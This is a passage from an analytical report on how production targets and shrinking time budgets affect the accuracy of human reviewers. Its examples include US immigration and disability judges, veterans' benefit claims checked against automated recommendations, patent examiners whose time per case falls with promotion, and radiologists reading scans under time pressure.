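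If the office in the same example kept its staff, AI would lengthen waits where hand processing would use less than about 76% of capacity, and shorten them above that. AI can therefore bring an overloaded office back within capacity if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand and enough of the work goes through AI.

Spending less time on each case can be reasonable when the queue is long. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a service that can run further tests on each customer while others wait. The best policy was generally to stop testing sooner as the queue grew, and sometimes to decide against what the test results indicated. Late decisions also harm people, and someone waiting for housing support may prefer a slightly riskier decision this week to a careful one months later.

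How much a reviewer should check depends on how much harm a missed error does and who bears it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it is wrong and checks it only if that chance is above a threshold. The threshold equals the harm from delaying everyone else, divided by the product of the harm from a missed error and the reviewer's skill. A busier queue raises the threshold. In one of their illustrations, it rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so the reviewer passes drafts without checking them even when they have almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

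That might be the best use of scarce time if the cost of an error includes the harm to the applicant. If the agency counts only its own repair work, and this is a quarter of the full cost, the threshold will be four times too high for the same cost of delay. Wang, Debo and colleagues (2010), in *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers*, similarly found that error costs to the service manager and to the patient can affect the best staffing level in different ways. A time budget that is efficient for the agency may therefore be bad for applicants.

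### The cases that software leaves behind

Time budgets can also become too short even when the target doesn't change. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 cases a day, of which 45 are easy and take 5 minutes each, and 15 are hard and take 13 minutes each. That takes 420 minutes, an average of 7 per case, and the easy cases leave time for the hard ones.

The agency then lets software decide the easy cases without a reviewer. The remaining hard cases still take 13 minutes each, so the reviewer can now finish 32 a day. The dashboard shows output down by nearly half because the average time per case has almost doubled, even though nobody is working more slowly. If the target stays at 60 a day, each hard case gets 7 minutes instead of 13.

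Staffing plans can contain the same mistake. The software now handles 75% of the cases, but those cases made up only 54% of the work. An office with ten reviewers would still need between four and five, while a manager who cut posts in proportion to cases would keep two or three.

The EDPS suggests that an automated welfare system should recognise unclear cases, such as those where income records conflict with what the applicant declared, and pass them to a person. This is a good use of reviewers, but it also removes the quick files that made the old average time per case possible. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. Any target based on the old tasks then needs revising. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an older observation by the researcher Bainbridge that automation leaves people with the jobs they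 are least suited to, which are watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in unfamiliar ways.

The change is easy to miss if the agency automates gradually, because a manager could mistake it for a slow month. If the software takes half of the easy cases, the reviewers' average time per case rises from 7 minutes to 8.2, and a realistic target falls from 60 cases to 51.

### When less time does no harm

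The model treats all reviewers as equally skilled. In the illustrative curve, the 5 is the number of minutes an ordinary reviewer needs to catch 63% of errors. An expert might need only two. A shorter time budget may therefore suit experts but be far too tight for new recruits.

It also gives every case the same attention, which a good reviewer wouldn't do. Suppose that 20 of the 84 cases show warning signs and contain 80% of the errors. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of those and passed the rest without review would miss about 2.6 errors, compared with 4.2 at the best uniform pace, and would finish early. But if the warning signs didn't predict errors, the same approach would miss 6.7. Triage of this kind depends on how well the signs predict errors, so somebody has to check some of the unflagged cases to find out whether they still do.

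Better tools can change the result more than harder work can. If a new tool cuts a careful check from 5 minutes to 3, the reviewer with 60 cases can correct all six errors in 372 minutes, whereas previously two had to go through uncorrected to meet the same target. A tool that drafts the written reasons would also help by reducing d, but not at 84 cases and five minutes per check, because the checks would leave no time for overrides.

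The model is too optimistic because it omits two things. Reviewers sometimes override correct outputs, and each of those mistakes also takes half an hour. Some reviewers who have time to override will still hold back for fear of the consequences, as advisers did in Poland.

A shorter time budget does no harm if it still leaves enough time for a careful check with the current tools and for the overrides that the current error rate requires. If the software improved until only 1% of its outputs were wrong, the reviewer in the first example would need 5.3 minutes per case instead of 8, and could handle 79 cases a day instead of 52. But people check less when errors are rare, and *Flow-by-Flow*, citing earlier research, warns that they miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain.

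## Production targets and performance dashboards

A target shortens reviews only if it reaches the people who do them. When a minister promises to clear a backlog, managers pass the promise on by setting a number of cases per person, showing reviewers how they are doing, including the results in their appraisals and attaching a penalty to bad ones. UK asylum caseworkers, US patent examiners and the US officials who decide disability, immigration and veterans' cases all have targets of this kind.

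### From an agency's goal to one person's appraisal

The US immigration courts moved from a general goal to individual quotas for judges in less than a year. The Department of Justice runs these courts through the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), and their judges decide whether people may stay in the country. In December 2017, the Attorney General called for faster decisions to reduce a backlog of about 650,000 cases. The following March, EOIR's director emailed the judges to announce new performance metrics and an accompanying dashboard (McHenry, 2018).

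To be rated satisfactory under the Department of Justice's performance plan, an immigration judge had to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of decisions sent back on appeal. Reilly's training slides, *Immigration Judge Performance Measures* (2018), added deadlines, such as finishing 85% of certain detained people's cases within three days of the hearing. The Blaze's *Department of Justice sets new quotas for immigration judges to clear backlog* (2018) reports that fewer than 560 cases counted as unsatisfactory and between 560 and 700 as needing improvement. Judges completed an average of 678 cases a year at the time.

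A dashboard on immigration judges' work computers showed them how many cases they had completed that year, according to Hoppock's *"Performance Dashboard" for each Immigration Judge*, a request for copies of the dashboards, which EOIR refused. A judge with 300 completions halfway through the year could see that they were 50 behind the pace needed to meet the annual target. A display like this creates pressure without ranking anyone, and adding colleagues' totals extends that pressure to people who have already met the target.

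Targets can become stricter as managers pass them down. Social Security judges had an annual target of 500 to 700 decisions, but Sullivan (2013), a judge who testified to Congress, said that managers always assigned at least 50 a month. That is at least 600 a year, 100 above the bottom of the range.

Staff who decide veterans' benefit claims face the most explicit penalties. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that anyone who misses a production target can be put on an improvement plan and then lose their job. Staff must also spend 80% of their working hours on cases, and employees say they no longer get relief for training, meetings or computer failures, so someone who loses a morning to a broken system has to make up the time on the remaining files. Managers have also brought back mandatory overtime, which gives staff more time, although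 tired reviewers may not use it well.

### What happens to the work nobody counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed why rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. The argument applies to any worker whose duties are not equally easy to measure. For example, if an agency can count the files a reviewer closes but not the time spent checking them, rewarding closures can reduce checking.

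1. An hour of checking is as tiring as an hour of closing, so the reviewer cares only about the total, n + h. Up to some comfortable total, H, the reviewer works willingly without a bonus.
2. The agency pays a salary β plus a bonus α for each hour's worth of closed files, which comes to β + αn.
3. If α is zero, the reviewer gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the H hours as the agency asks.
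4. If α is above zero, moving an hour from checking to closing raises the reviewer's pay by α and costs no extra effort. The reviewer keeps moving hours until h is zero, and may also work beyond H.
5. If unchecked files are worthless to the agency, it has bought longer hours and received nothing of value. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the agency can count closed files perfectly.

The result is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions. Unchecked files usually have some value, since most of them are right. If careful checking also makes files quicker to close, a bonus for closing them does less damage and may even help. An agency that can measure quality can reward both checking and closing files, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the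 rest to another. For example, an agency could set targets for the clerks who send out decisions but not for the reviewers who check them.

Public agencies rarely pay reviewers per case, and their targets work more like thresholds. An immigration judge who completed 700 cases met the target and gained nothing on that measure by completing more. A threshold that a careful reviewer can easily meet should therefore distort the work very little. If it is slightly out of reach for a careful reviewer, every hour spent checking puts the reviewer's rating at risk.

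Thresholds can also move through the ratchet effect, in which fast work this year tends to raise next year's target. Economists described it in Soviet factories, whose managers hid spare capacity so that planners would not demand more. Suppose ten reviewers each close 50 files a day, and the agency sets each year's target at the previous year's average. Three of them then cut their checks short and close 60 each, which raises the average, and so the next target, to 53. The other seven are now below target. If they speed up to meet each new target while the three stay at 60, the target rises to about 55 the following year and approaches 60 in later years, which is the pace of the reviewers who check least.

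Reviewers who expect this have a reason to hold back, so the agency also loses real improvements. A reviewer who finds a quicker and equally safe way to check a payslip is better off keeping quiet about it.

The US systems offer little direct evidence of a ratchet. EOIR set its target 3% above the existing average but did not raise it afterwards. The Department of Veterans Affairs did increase the quota for attorneys at its appeals board, but NOTUS describes this as following the end of the union contracts rather than a burst of fast work. The better-documented problem is that agencies set targets above what many of their staff were already doing.

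### Social Security judges and the quicker answer

Administrative law judges at the Social Security Administration hear appeals from people denied disability benefits. In October 2007 their chief judge set a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient decisions" a year. With 1,800 working hours in a year, 500 decisions allow 3.6 hours each for the file, the hearing and the written reasons, and 700 allow 2.6. The agency's Office of Audit (2017) reported that 59% of judges met the goal by the 2010 fiscal year, up from 44% when it began.

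The judges' union sued the Social Security Administration in 2013. *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'* (Ohlemacher, 2013) reports the union's claim that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, because awards were quicker. Nobody appeals an award, but an applicant can take a denial to court, so the judge has to write it carefully. However, Courthouse News pointed out that the union's president could not name any judge who had awarded benefits for this reason.

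The judges lost *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* in the federal appeals court. In the court's opinion, Posner (2015) treated the goal as a quota for the sake of argument and accepted that a high enough quota lowers quality. He compared the judges to workers deboning chickens on a sped-up conveyor belt. But he concluded that the law they relied on, which protected their independence, did not cover the unintended side effects of a heavier workload, since otherwise an agency could break the law simply by hiring too few judges. He allowed that an extreme limit, such as 15 minutes per hearing, might violate applicants' right to due process. Judge Ripple agreed with the result but warned that officials with good motives can still seriously impair a court's work.

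The court upheld the dismissal of the case without a trial, so nobody tested whether the quota had caused wrong awards. Posner mentioned evidence that the judges who decide the most cases award benefits more often. That fits the union's account, but a generous judge would also decide more cases simply because awards take less time to write.

If the union was right, time pressure favours the quickest answer, whether harsh or kind, and here that was an award. For someone checking a program's output, the quickest answer is usually to agree. The lawsuit was only about targets, not software recommendations.

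### Immigration judges after the quota

In the quota's first year, 63% of immigration judges fell short of the required 700 completions. Individual totals ranged from 36 to 2,087, according to *Immigration Judges Quotas and Deadlines Data Analysis FY 2019* by the judges' union, NAIJ. The union expected this because judges handle very different kinds of case. A judge with many short hearings could meet the quota comfortably, while a judge with long, contested asylum claims could find it impossible.

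EOIR revoked the individual metrics in October 2021. In fiscal year 2024, 735 judges completed an average of about 958 cases each, 41% more than the average when EOIR announced the quota. Owen (2025), the agency's acting director, takes this as proof in *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* that 700 was easy to meet and that critics had been dishonest or hypocritical. The figures equally suggest that EOIR did not need an individual quota to get high output. They do not measure accuracy, and a completion can be a full asylum decision or an order that simply ends the proceedings.

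In a September 2025 memo, Owen declined to bring back individual measures "at the present time" and set targets for whole courts. Each court should complete 95% of ordinary removal cases within a year, or within 60 days if the person is detained, and 95% of full hearings on the day first scheduled. Peyton, a Chicago lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'*, called the metrics unachievable for understaffed courts.

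A court-wide target, unlike an individual quota, lets managers move cases between judges. Owen also lists extra staff among the possible responses when a court falls behind. If no staff arrive, the judges still have to shorten their hearings or miss the target. EOIR says it cut pending cases from more than 4.18 million in January 2025 to under 3.75 million within the year. Its memos set no role for automated recommendations, so the immigration courts, like the Social Security case, provide evidence only about targets.

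### Veterans' claims and the 4.7-minute check

Software plays a larger part at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which decides disability claims for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its most striking case of hurried review, however, involved a senior employee at the Philadelphia office who checked decisions that colleagues had prepared and gave the final authorisation.

*Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, found that one employee authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, some 19 times the national average for the job. The employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, while authorisers elsewhere spent about 21. Auditors re-examined 32 of the authorisations and found errors in 27. From this sample, they estimated that 84%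 of the employee's decisions in the first half of 2024 contained at least one error. Some errors were only procedural, but others led to at least $2.2 million in improper payments.

The auditors thought some of the errors probably happened because the employee had not opened the necessary documents. But the 84% can't show how many errors came from haste without the same figure for authorisers who took 21 minutes. The office's director also argued that the employee mostly received simple claims, which a supervisor had already screened for some kinds of error.

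The incentives in the multitask argument applied to the managers too. This employee's completions made up more than 35% of the office's goal every year, and the director's own performance standards included that goal. Senior officials elsewhere noticed the pace in 2023, and one called it "Definitely a red flag." The office responded by limiting authorisations to eight to ten an hour, which still left only six to eight minutes for each.

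The employee also met the official quality standard in all three years. Quality reviewers generally checked three files a month, or about 0.1% of the employee's output. The small sample can't fully explain this result, because if 84% of decisions contain an error, three random files will all be clean only about once in 240 months. The quality reviewers probably counted fewer things as errors than the auditors did.

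In defence of its wider record, the VA can cite a fall in the backlog of claims waiting at least 125 days, from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000 in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of claims that the VA scored as free of errors rose from about 79% to 83%. An official gave Congress a higher figure of 93.95%, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, but that figure counts individual issues, and a claim can contain several. If each issue has a 94% chance of being right, a claim with three issues has about an 83% chance of being entirely right, so the two figures are compatible.

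An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that VBA uses a limited checklist and that auditors find more errors. For example, VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that 34% of the 27,100 cases proposing or making cuts to veterans' benefits in 2024 contained an error. These cases may not be typical. A lenient checklist can also measure a trend correctly if it stays the same, so accuracy may have improved even if the reported rate is too high.

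VBA's rating program applies rules to recommend a decision, which staff can override, as FedScoop explains. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined whether staff used overrides appropriately. According to the VA OIG summary, improper payments and unnecessary medical examinations cost about $67,200, but that figure excludes cases in which staff accepted a wrong recommendation. In February 2026, VBA released a new dashboard to help it oversee overrides. If managers review only overrides, staff have another reason to accept the program's recommendations.

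Other VA audits concern software that decides claims without a human reviewer. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found a legal or procedural deficiency in nearly all of about 8,100 automated decisions or their notification letters. The evidence usually still supported the award, though the auditors estimated that at least 2% of decisions led to improper payments. VBA also checked automated decisions against a less rigorous list than it used for human decisions. MeriTalk reports that, in a separate audit, the inspector general estimated that 83% of 12,500 automated death-benefit claims contained an error.

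These audits measure hurried checking and faulty software separately. A veterans' lawyer told NOTUS that overworked staff have an incentive to approve whatever the AI has approved. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's opinion. Hurried checking and faulty software may occur together more often in future. Thomas (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges to Modernizing Technology and Adopting AI*, told Congress that the VA expects generative AI to help with preliminary decisions on disability claims.

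### Testing a quality score against the courts

A good measure of quality could offset a production target, because reviewers would then lose something by skipping checks. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals against VBA's decisions, ran a programme that allows a rare test of this. For nearly 15 years it chose 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

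Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good to begin with. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare their outcomes. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions failed in court. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues), by the same four researchers, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

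The Board was reporting accuracy of 91–95% at the time. That is compatible with a high failure rate in court, since veterans appeal only some decisions. If they appeal 60 out of 1,000 and the court sends back 48, it has returned 80% of appeals but less than 5% of all decisions. More damagingly, Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of errors.

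The Board's definition of an error helps explain this. Curda (2023), in *Board of Veterans’ Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process*, told Congress that the attorneys looked only for mistakes they considered "undebatable". Judges could ignore their advice, and the Board did not monitor whether they corrected the errors. The court most often returned cases because the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

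Board officials replied that whether an explanation is inadequate is subjective and that the court rarely reverses the result. A badly explained decision can still be right, but many cases go back to the Board because the VA's own lawyers agree to it, which generally means admitting an error or a need for more information. Ho and colleagues argue that the programme probably failed by design, because counting more errors would have lowered the accuracy score that the Board wanted to keep high.

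The experiment tested the quality score, not the production quota, and people wrote the drafts. The Board has since raised its attorneys' quota, and in a survey commissioned by their union, about 97% said this made errors more likely. The court's figures can't yet confirm that, because cases decided under the new quota take time to reach the court. Between the 2019 and 2022 fiscal years, before the increase, the court already sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases appealed to it, according to Curda. NOTUS reports that the rate has stayed high since.

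### The case for targets

Slow decisions also do serious harm. Disputed veterans' claims took an average of seven years to resolve, according to Stanford News. In one quarter of 2016, 7% of the cases that VBA counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died waiting.

Output also varies more than differences in caseload can easily explain. In the 2010 fiscal year, individual Social Security judges issued between 1 and 3,620 decisions and awarded benefits to between 8.6% and 99.7% of applicants. A judge who issued one decision may have just joined or been ill, but a judge who issued 3,620 had about half an hour for each case. An expected range gives managers a reason to question the fastest judges as well as the slowest.

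Slow work is not always careful, since a reviewer may lose hours to missing records, clumsy software or rereading a file after an interruption. The Board's programme gave thousands of drafts an extra reading by expert attorneys, but those drafts did no better in court. More time helps only if reviewers use it to look for the errors that matter and someone corrects them. *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* therefore recommends performance management along with training, better tools and stronger quality checks.

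The VA has begun using production figures to identify employees who may be working too fast. According to The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?*, an official told Congress in 2026 that new monitoring flags unusually high output and triggers extra quality reviews. Such a system would probably have flagged the Philadelphia authoriser within weeks, but the extra reviews would still need a stricter checklist than the one that employee passed for three years.

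## Patent examination: what happens when experts get less time per case

Patent examination offers the strongest causal evidence on time budgets from outside the laboratory. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), most promotions cut the time an examiner gets for each application, so researchers can compare the same person's decisions before and after the cut. The Philadelphia veterans' case had no error rate for slower work to compare against. The examiners were checking people's applications rather than a program's output, so the results are evidence about haste, not automation bias.

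### Approval by default

An examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious from what people already knew. The average application gets about 19 hours, including arguments with the applicant's lawyer.

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant one unless they can find and write up a legal ground for refusal. Refusals for obviousness take the longest because the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have thought of doing the same. Showing that an invention isn't new requires only one document that already describes it.

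A reviewer who has to justify disagreeing with a program, but not agreeing with it, is in much the same position as a patent examiner, and the override ceiling applies to both. If examiners instead had to prove that each invention deserved a patent, those who ran out of time would tend to refuse patents wrongly.

### The same examiner with fewer hours

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014, published in a journal in 2017), the American law professors Frakes and Wasserman matched records of 1.4 million applications from 2001 to 2012 to staff rosters showing the pay grade and years of service of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical team, so a newly promoted examiner should not start to receive applications for better inventions.

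Most examiners in the study worked at grades GS-7 to GS-14 of the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours they are allotted per application by roughly 10–15%, on the reasonable assumption that better examiners work faster. The table shows those hours for a complex field (artificial intelligence) and a simple one (compound tools), and how many percentage points an examiner's grant rate has risen since GS-7.

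| Grade | Hours, AI | Hours, tools | Rise in grant rate | Rise after separating out experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so a rise of 11 to 19 points is large. As expected, the share of a patent's prior art that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had found also fell between GS-7 and GS-14, by 4 points from an average of 55%. Obviousness fell by a similar amount as a share of all grounds for rejection.

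Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as much time per application as those at grade GS-7, the patent office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. The calculation uses their larger estimates, so the true figure may be lower.

The early cuts in examination time seem to have done little harm. Between GS-7 and GS-11, an examiner of AI patents lost 10 hours per application, but the grant rate rose by only 1.6 points once experience was separated out. Between GS-11 and GS-14, the examiner lost another 12 hours and the rate rose by 9.2 points. This pattern would fit the idea that cuts start to matter only when they leave too little time for a careful check.

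### Experience and supervision

Promoted examiners have more experience and higher pay as well as fewer hours per application, but neither experience nor pay explains why grant rates jump at promotion. An earlier study that compared different examiners had found that the experienced ones granted more. But when Frakes and Wasserman followed individuals, they found that grant rates jumped on promotion and eventually fell between promotions. Among examiners who stayed at GS-14 for nine years or more, the rate ended about 7 points below its level when they reached that grade, even though they were still getting pay rises within it.

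Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign some, and then all, of their decisions without a senior colleague's approval. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, when the formal supervision stayed the same. They also point out that rejections for obviousness, the slowest kind, fell the most, while rejections for unpatentable subject matter didn't fall at all. Examiners who were merely slacking would have had no particular reason to cut the slowest kind most.

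These are good replies, but they don't settle how much of the effect is due to time. In the last column of the table, 5.8 of the 10.8 points come from the two promotions that loosen supervision. Frakes and Wasserman also accept that supervisors may informally relax their checks earlier than the rules specify.

### Were the extra patents mistakes?

A higher grant rate could mean that examiners made more errors or that they stopped refusing good inventions. To help distinguish the two, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether owners paid to renew their patents. Patents granted by an examiner at GS-14 were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted by the same examiner at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight.

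The eight-year figure is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. Suppose an examiner's grant rate rises from 55% to 74%, so that 19 of every 74 patents are extra. Even if the owners abandoned all 19, the renewal rate would fall by at most about 26 points. Something else must also have reduced renewals. Also, owners renew patents that make money, which are not always the ones that meet the legal standard.

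*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, uses a better test: whether the European Patent Office approved the same inventions. The European office applies similar legal standards, but its examiners get more time and work in teams. Its refusals aren't always right, but a patent approved by both offices is more likely to be valid than one approved only by the American office.

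The study concentrates on "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dose or whether it comes as a capsule. These patents can delay cheaper generic versions. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that were also approved in Europe was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before. There was no sign of a decline before the promotion. For patents on active ingredients, the drop was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. Frakes and Wasserman had predicted a smaller effect for these patents because chemical structures are easier to search for and the rules on them are clearer.

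The drop in quality had largely disappeared by the end of the year. Examiners may have adapted to the faster pace or relaxed for a while after earning the promotion. The lasting effect is probably smaller than 9.7 points per promotion, because GS-14 examiners were only about 10 points below GS-11 examiners, and three promotions separate the two grades.

The best evidence against the relaxation theory comes from February 2010, when the USPTO gave every examiner two more hours per application without requiring a promotion. In the 2020 version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman found that European approval of secondary patents was 9.1 points higher in the two years after this change than in the two years before. Approval of active-ingredient patents barely moved. Because every examiner got the extra hours, there was no comparison group, and other events around 2010 may have contributed to the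 increase.

Promotions also appeared to do less damage when the European office had examined the invention first. The American examiner could then often read its search report. This suggests that help with the search can make up for some of the lost time.

### What more time would cost

Scholars disagree about whether it is worth paying to prevent the mistakes that rushed examiners may make. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was "rationally ignorant" because few patents ever matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let the courts examine those few closely than to examine every application thoroughly. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, redid the calculation with their own estimates and concluded that more thorough examination would be worth the cost.

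Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, reports an estimate that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and lead to about 80,000 fewer patents. The estimated savings total more than $900 million: over $490 million in lawsuits, over $110 million in challenges before the patent office's own appeal board and about $300 million in examination costs. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) gives a higher figure for savings on lawsuits, nearly $572 million, but this is still less than the $660 million cost.

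The argument about administrative costs therefore depends on the last $300 million, a saving that assumes examiners with more time would write fewer unproductive rejections. Frakes and Wasserman had earlier found that examiners close to a deadline often issue poor rejections rather than approvals, which adds rounds of argument. Jotwell's reviewer finds the estimates valuable but asks whether more time would reduce those rounds, and whether the office could hire enough good examiners.

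Doubling every examiner's hours would also go beyond the data. A GS-14 examiner would get roughly what a GS-7 examiner gets now, which the study covers, but a GS-7 examiner would get far more time than anyone in the study. Frakes and Wasserman's later reform proposal (The Hamilton Project, 2023) fits their evidence better because it would give extra time particularly to examiners at the higher grades.

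The drug patent study estimates the effects of a smaller reform that would give examiners 50% more time for about 23,400 secondary applications a year. This would cost the office about $20 million and save an estimated $32 million in litigation costs (plausible range $4 million to $47 million). The effect on drug prices would be more important, because the average drug's last patent would expire 162 days sooner. The courts would have removed about two thirds of that time anyway, which leaves a gain of 52 days. Across the roughly 119 drugs approved each year, that adds up to almost 17 years of earlier competition, worth $3.9 billion to buyers.

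Most of the $3.9 billion that buyers would gain would come out of drug companies' profits. The gain from more people getting the drugs is only about $90 million. Lower profits might also discourage research, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that one year of the reform could lead to between 0.15 and 1.1 fewer new drugs. The loss would outweigh the buyers' gain if each missing drug was worth at least $3.5 billion to society under the high estimate, or $26 billion under the low one. They don't settle whether it would, which depends more on the economics of drug research than on patent examiners.

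### Higher targets and AI searches in 2025–26

Examination times hardly changed between 1976 and 2019, apart from the two hours added in 2010. The patent office revised them in 2019 and again later, as Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing* reports, so the hours in the table are out of date. A GS-12 examiner now gets 19 to 35 hours per application, depending on the technology. That works out at roughly 14 to 26 hours for a GS-14 and 27 to 50 for a GS-7.

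USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) sets out the production targets that the office raised in October 2025. To be rated fully successful, an examiner must now reach 100% of the production goal, up from 95%. An examiner who only just met the old standard therefore has 5% less time per application. GS-15 examiners also have a higher goal, and the two changes together cut their time by about 12%, as much as a promotion did in the studies, though they handled under 3% of applications in the 2001–12 data. The office also made it harder to earn extra time for interviewing applicants and reading long lists of prior art.

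Other changes work in the opposite direction. Quality now counts for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%, though the weight on production rose by the same amount. This should reduce the multitask problem of rewarding only what is easy to count. Supervisors must also check a senior examiner's first decision on every application before it goes out, including any claims the examiner wants to allow. That is a sensible place to look for approvals by default, but many patents are granted in later rounds, which supervisors only sample. The checks also take up supervisors' time.

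The office is also trying to hire more examiners. Datta and Shinbashi (2026) put the current number at nearly 9,000, with money in the 2026 budget for 1,500 more. In 2026 the USPTO director said the office was about halfway to its hiring goal. The new jobs are not remote, and the office ended union representation for patent staff in August 2025, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). Both may make it harder to recruit and keep people. Applicants benefit from faster examination, and the director cited research that cutting the wait by one week adds about $35,000 to the value of an average US company.

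AI might make up for some of the lost time. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, describes a pilot for applications filed between October 2025 and April 2026, in which an AI tool searches the prior art before examination starts and lists up to ten documents in order of relevance. If the list works as well as a European search report, examiners may be able to work faster without granting more bad patents. They would still have to decide whether the documents make the invention obvious, and keep searching if the best document isn't among the ten.

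*As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip under the new targets. The USPTO's presentation of the targets doesn't estimate their effect on accuracy, and the tests in the earlier studies are slow because owners of patents granted in 2026 won't reach the four-year renewal until 2030, and many lawsuits come later. The supervisors' new checks could provide an earlier indication if the office published how often they change a decision.

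## Reading speed and diagnostic error in radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images and write a report for whoever is treating the patient. Researchers can check their work by asking other specialists to read the same scan, whereas a bad patent may take years to discover. Most research on radiologists' speed doesn't involve AI, so it covers only the effects of haste. Newer studies examine how radiologists perform when software marks the image or drafts the report.

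### Five radiologists at double speed

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, five senior radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, at twice that speed. (A CT scan is a stack of X-ray images that show the body in slices.) They made 6 major misses in the 60 scans reported at normal speed (10%) and 16 in the 60 reported at double speed (about 27%).

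Rushing increases major misses more per hour than per scan. If a radiologist reads ten scans at normal speed with one major miss, the same radiologist at double speed would read twenty in the same time, with about five major misses.

Each radiologist read a randomly chosen set of scans at the faster speed, so the study was a real test of the effect of haste, but it included only five radiologists. Four did worse at the faster speed and one did better. If speed made no difference, at least four out of five would still do worse about 19% of the time. The published significance test (p = 0.032) compared scans rather than radiologists, so it makes the result look stronger than a sample of five radiologists can support.

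The speed was also artificial, because the radiologists had to double their self-reported normal pace at once. A quota usually tightens by a few percent, and people have months to adapt. A 10% cut in reading time might do much less than a fifth of the harm of a 50% cut.

In experiments with single chest X-rays, radiologists missed more cancers when they saw the image for a second or less than when they had at least four seconds, but in some of them four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. Radiologists noticed obvious cancers in a quarter of a second and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. These results suggest that extra time helps most when the reader has very little of it, as with the patent examiners.

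### Busy shifts and long days

Hospital records cover far more scans than any experiment. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) counted the errors that an American teaching hospital recorded in more than 250,000 brain and spine scans between 2014 and 2020.

| Scans read in the shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
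| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

On shifts of 67 to 90 scans, the error rate was 3.03. This is 2.26 times the rate on the quietest shifts, or 126% higher, although the paper reports it as 226% higher. With the same correction, bringing every shift down to the quietest group's error rate would cut errors by 43%, not the reported 57%.

The researchers chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate the difference between them. They also didn't adjust for shift length, so 40 scans in six hours counted the same as 40 in twelve. But busy shifts may contain more simple scans, in which case the table understates the effect of volume on a scan of given difficulty.

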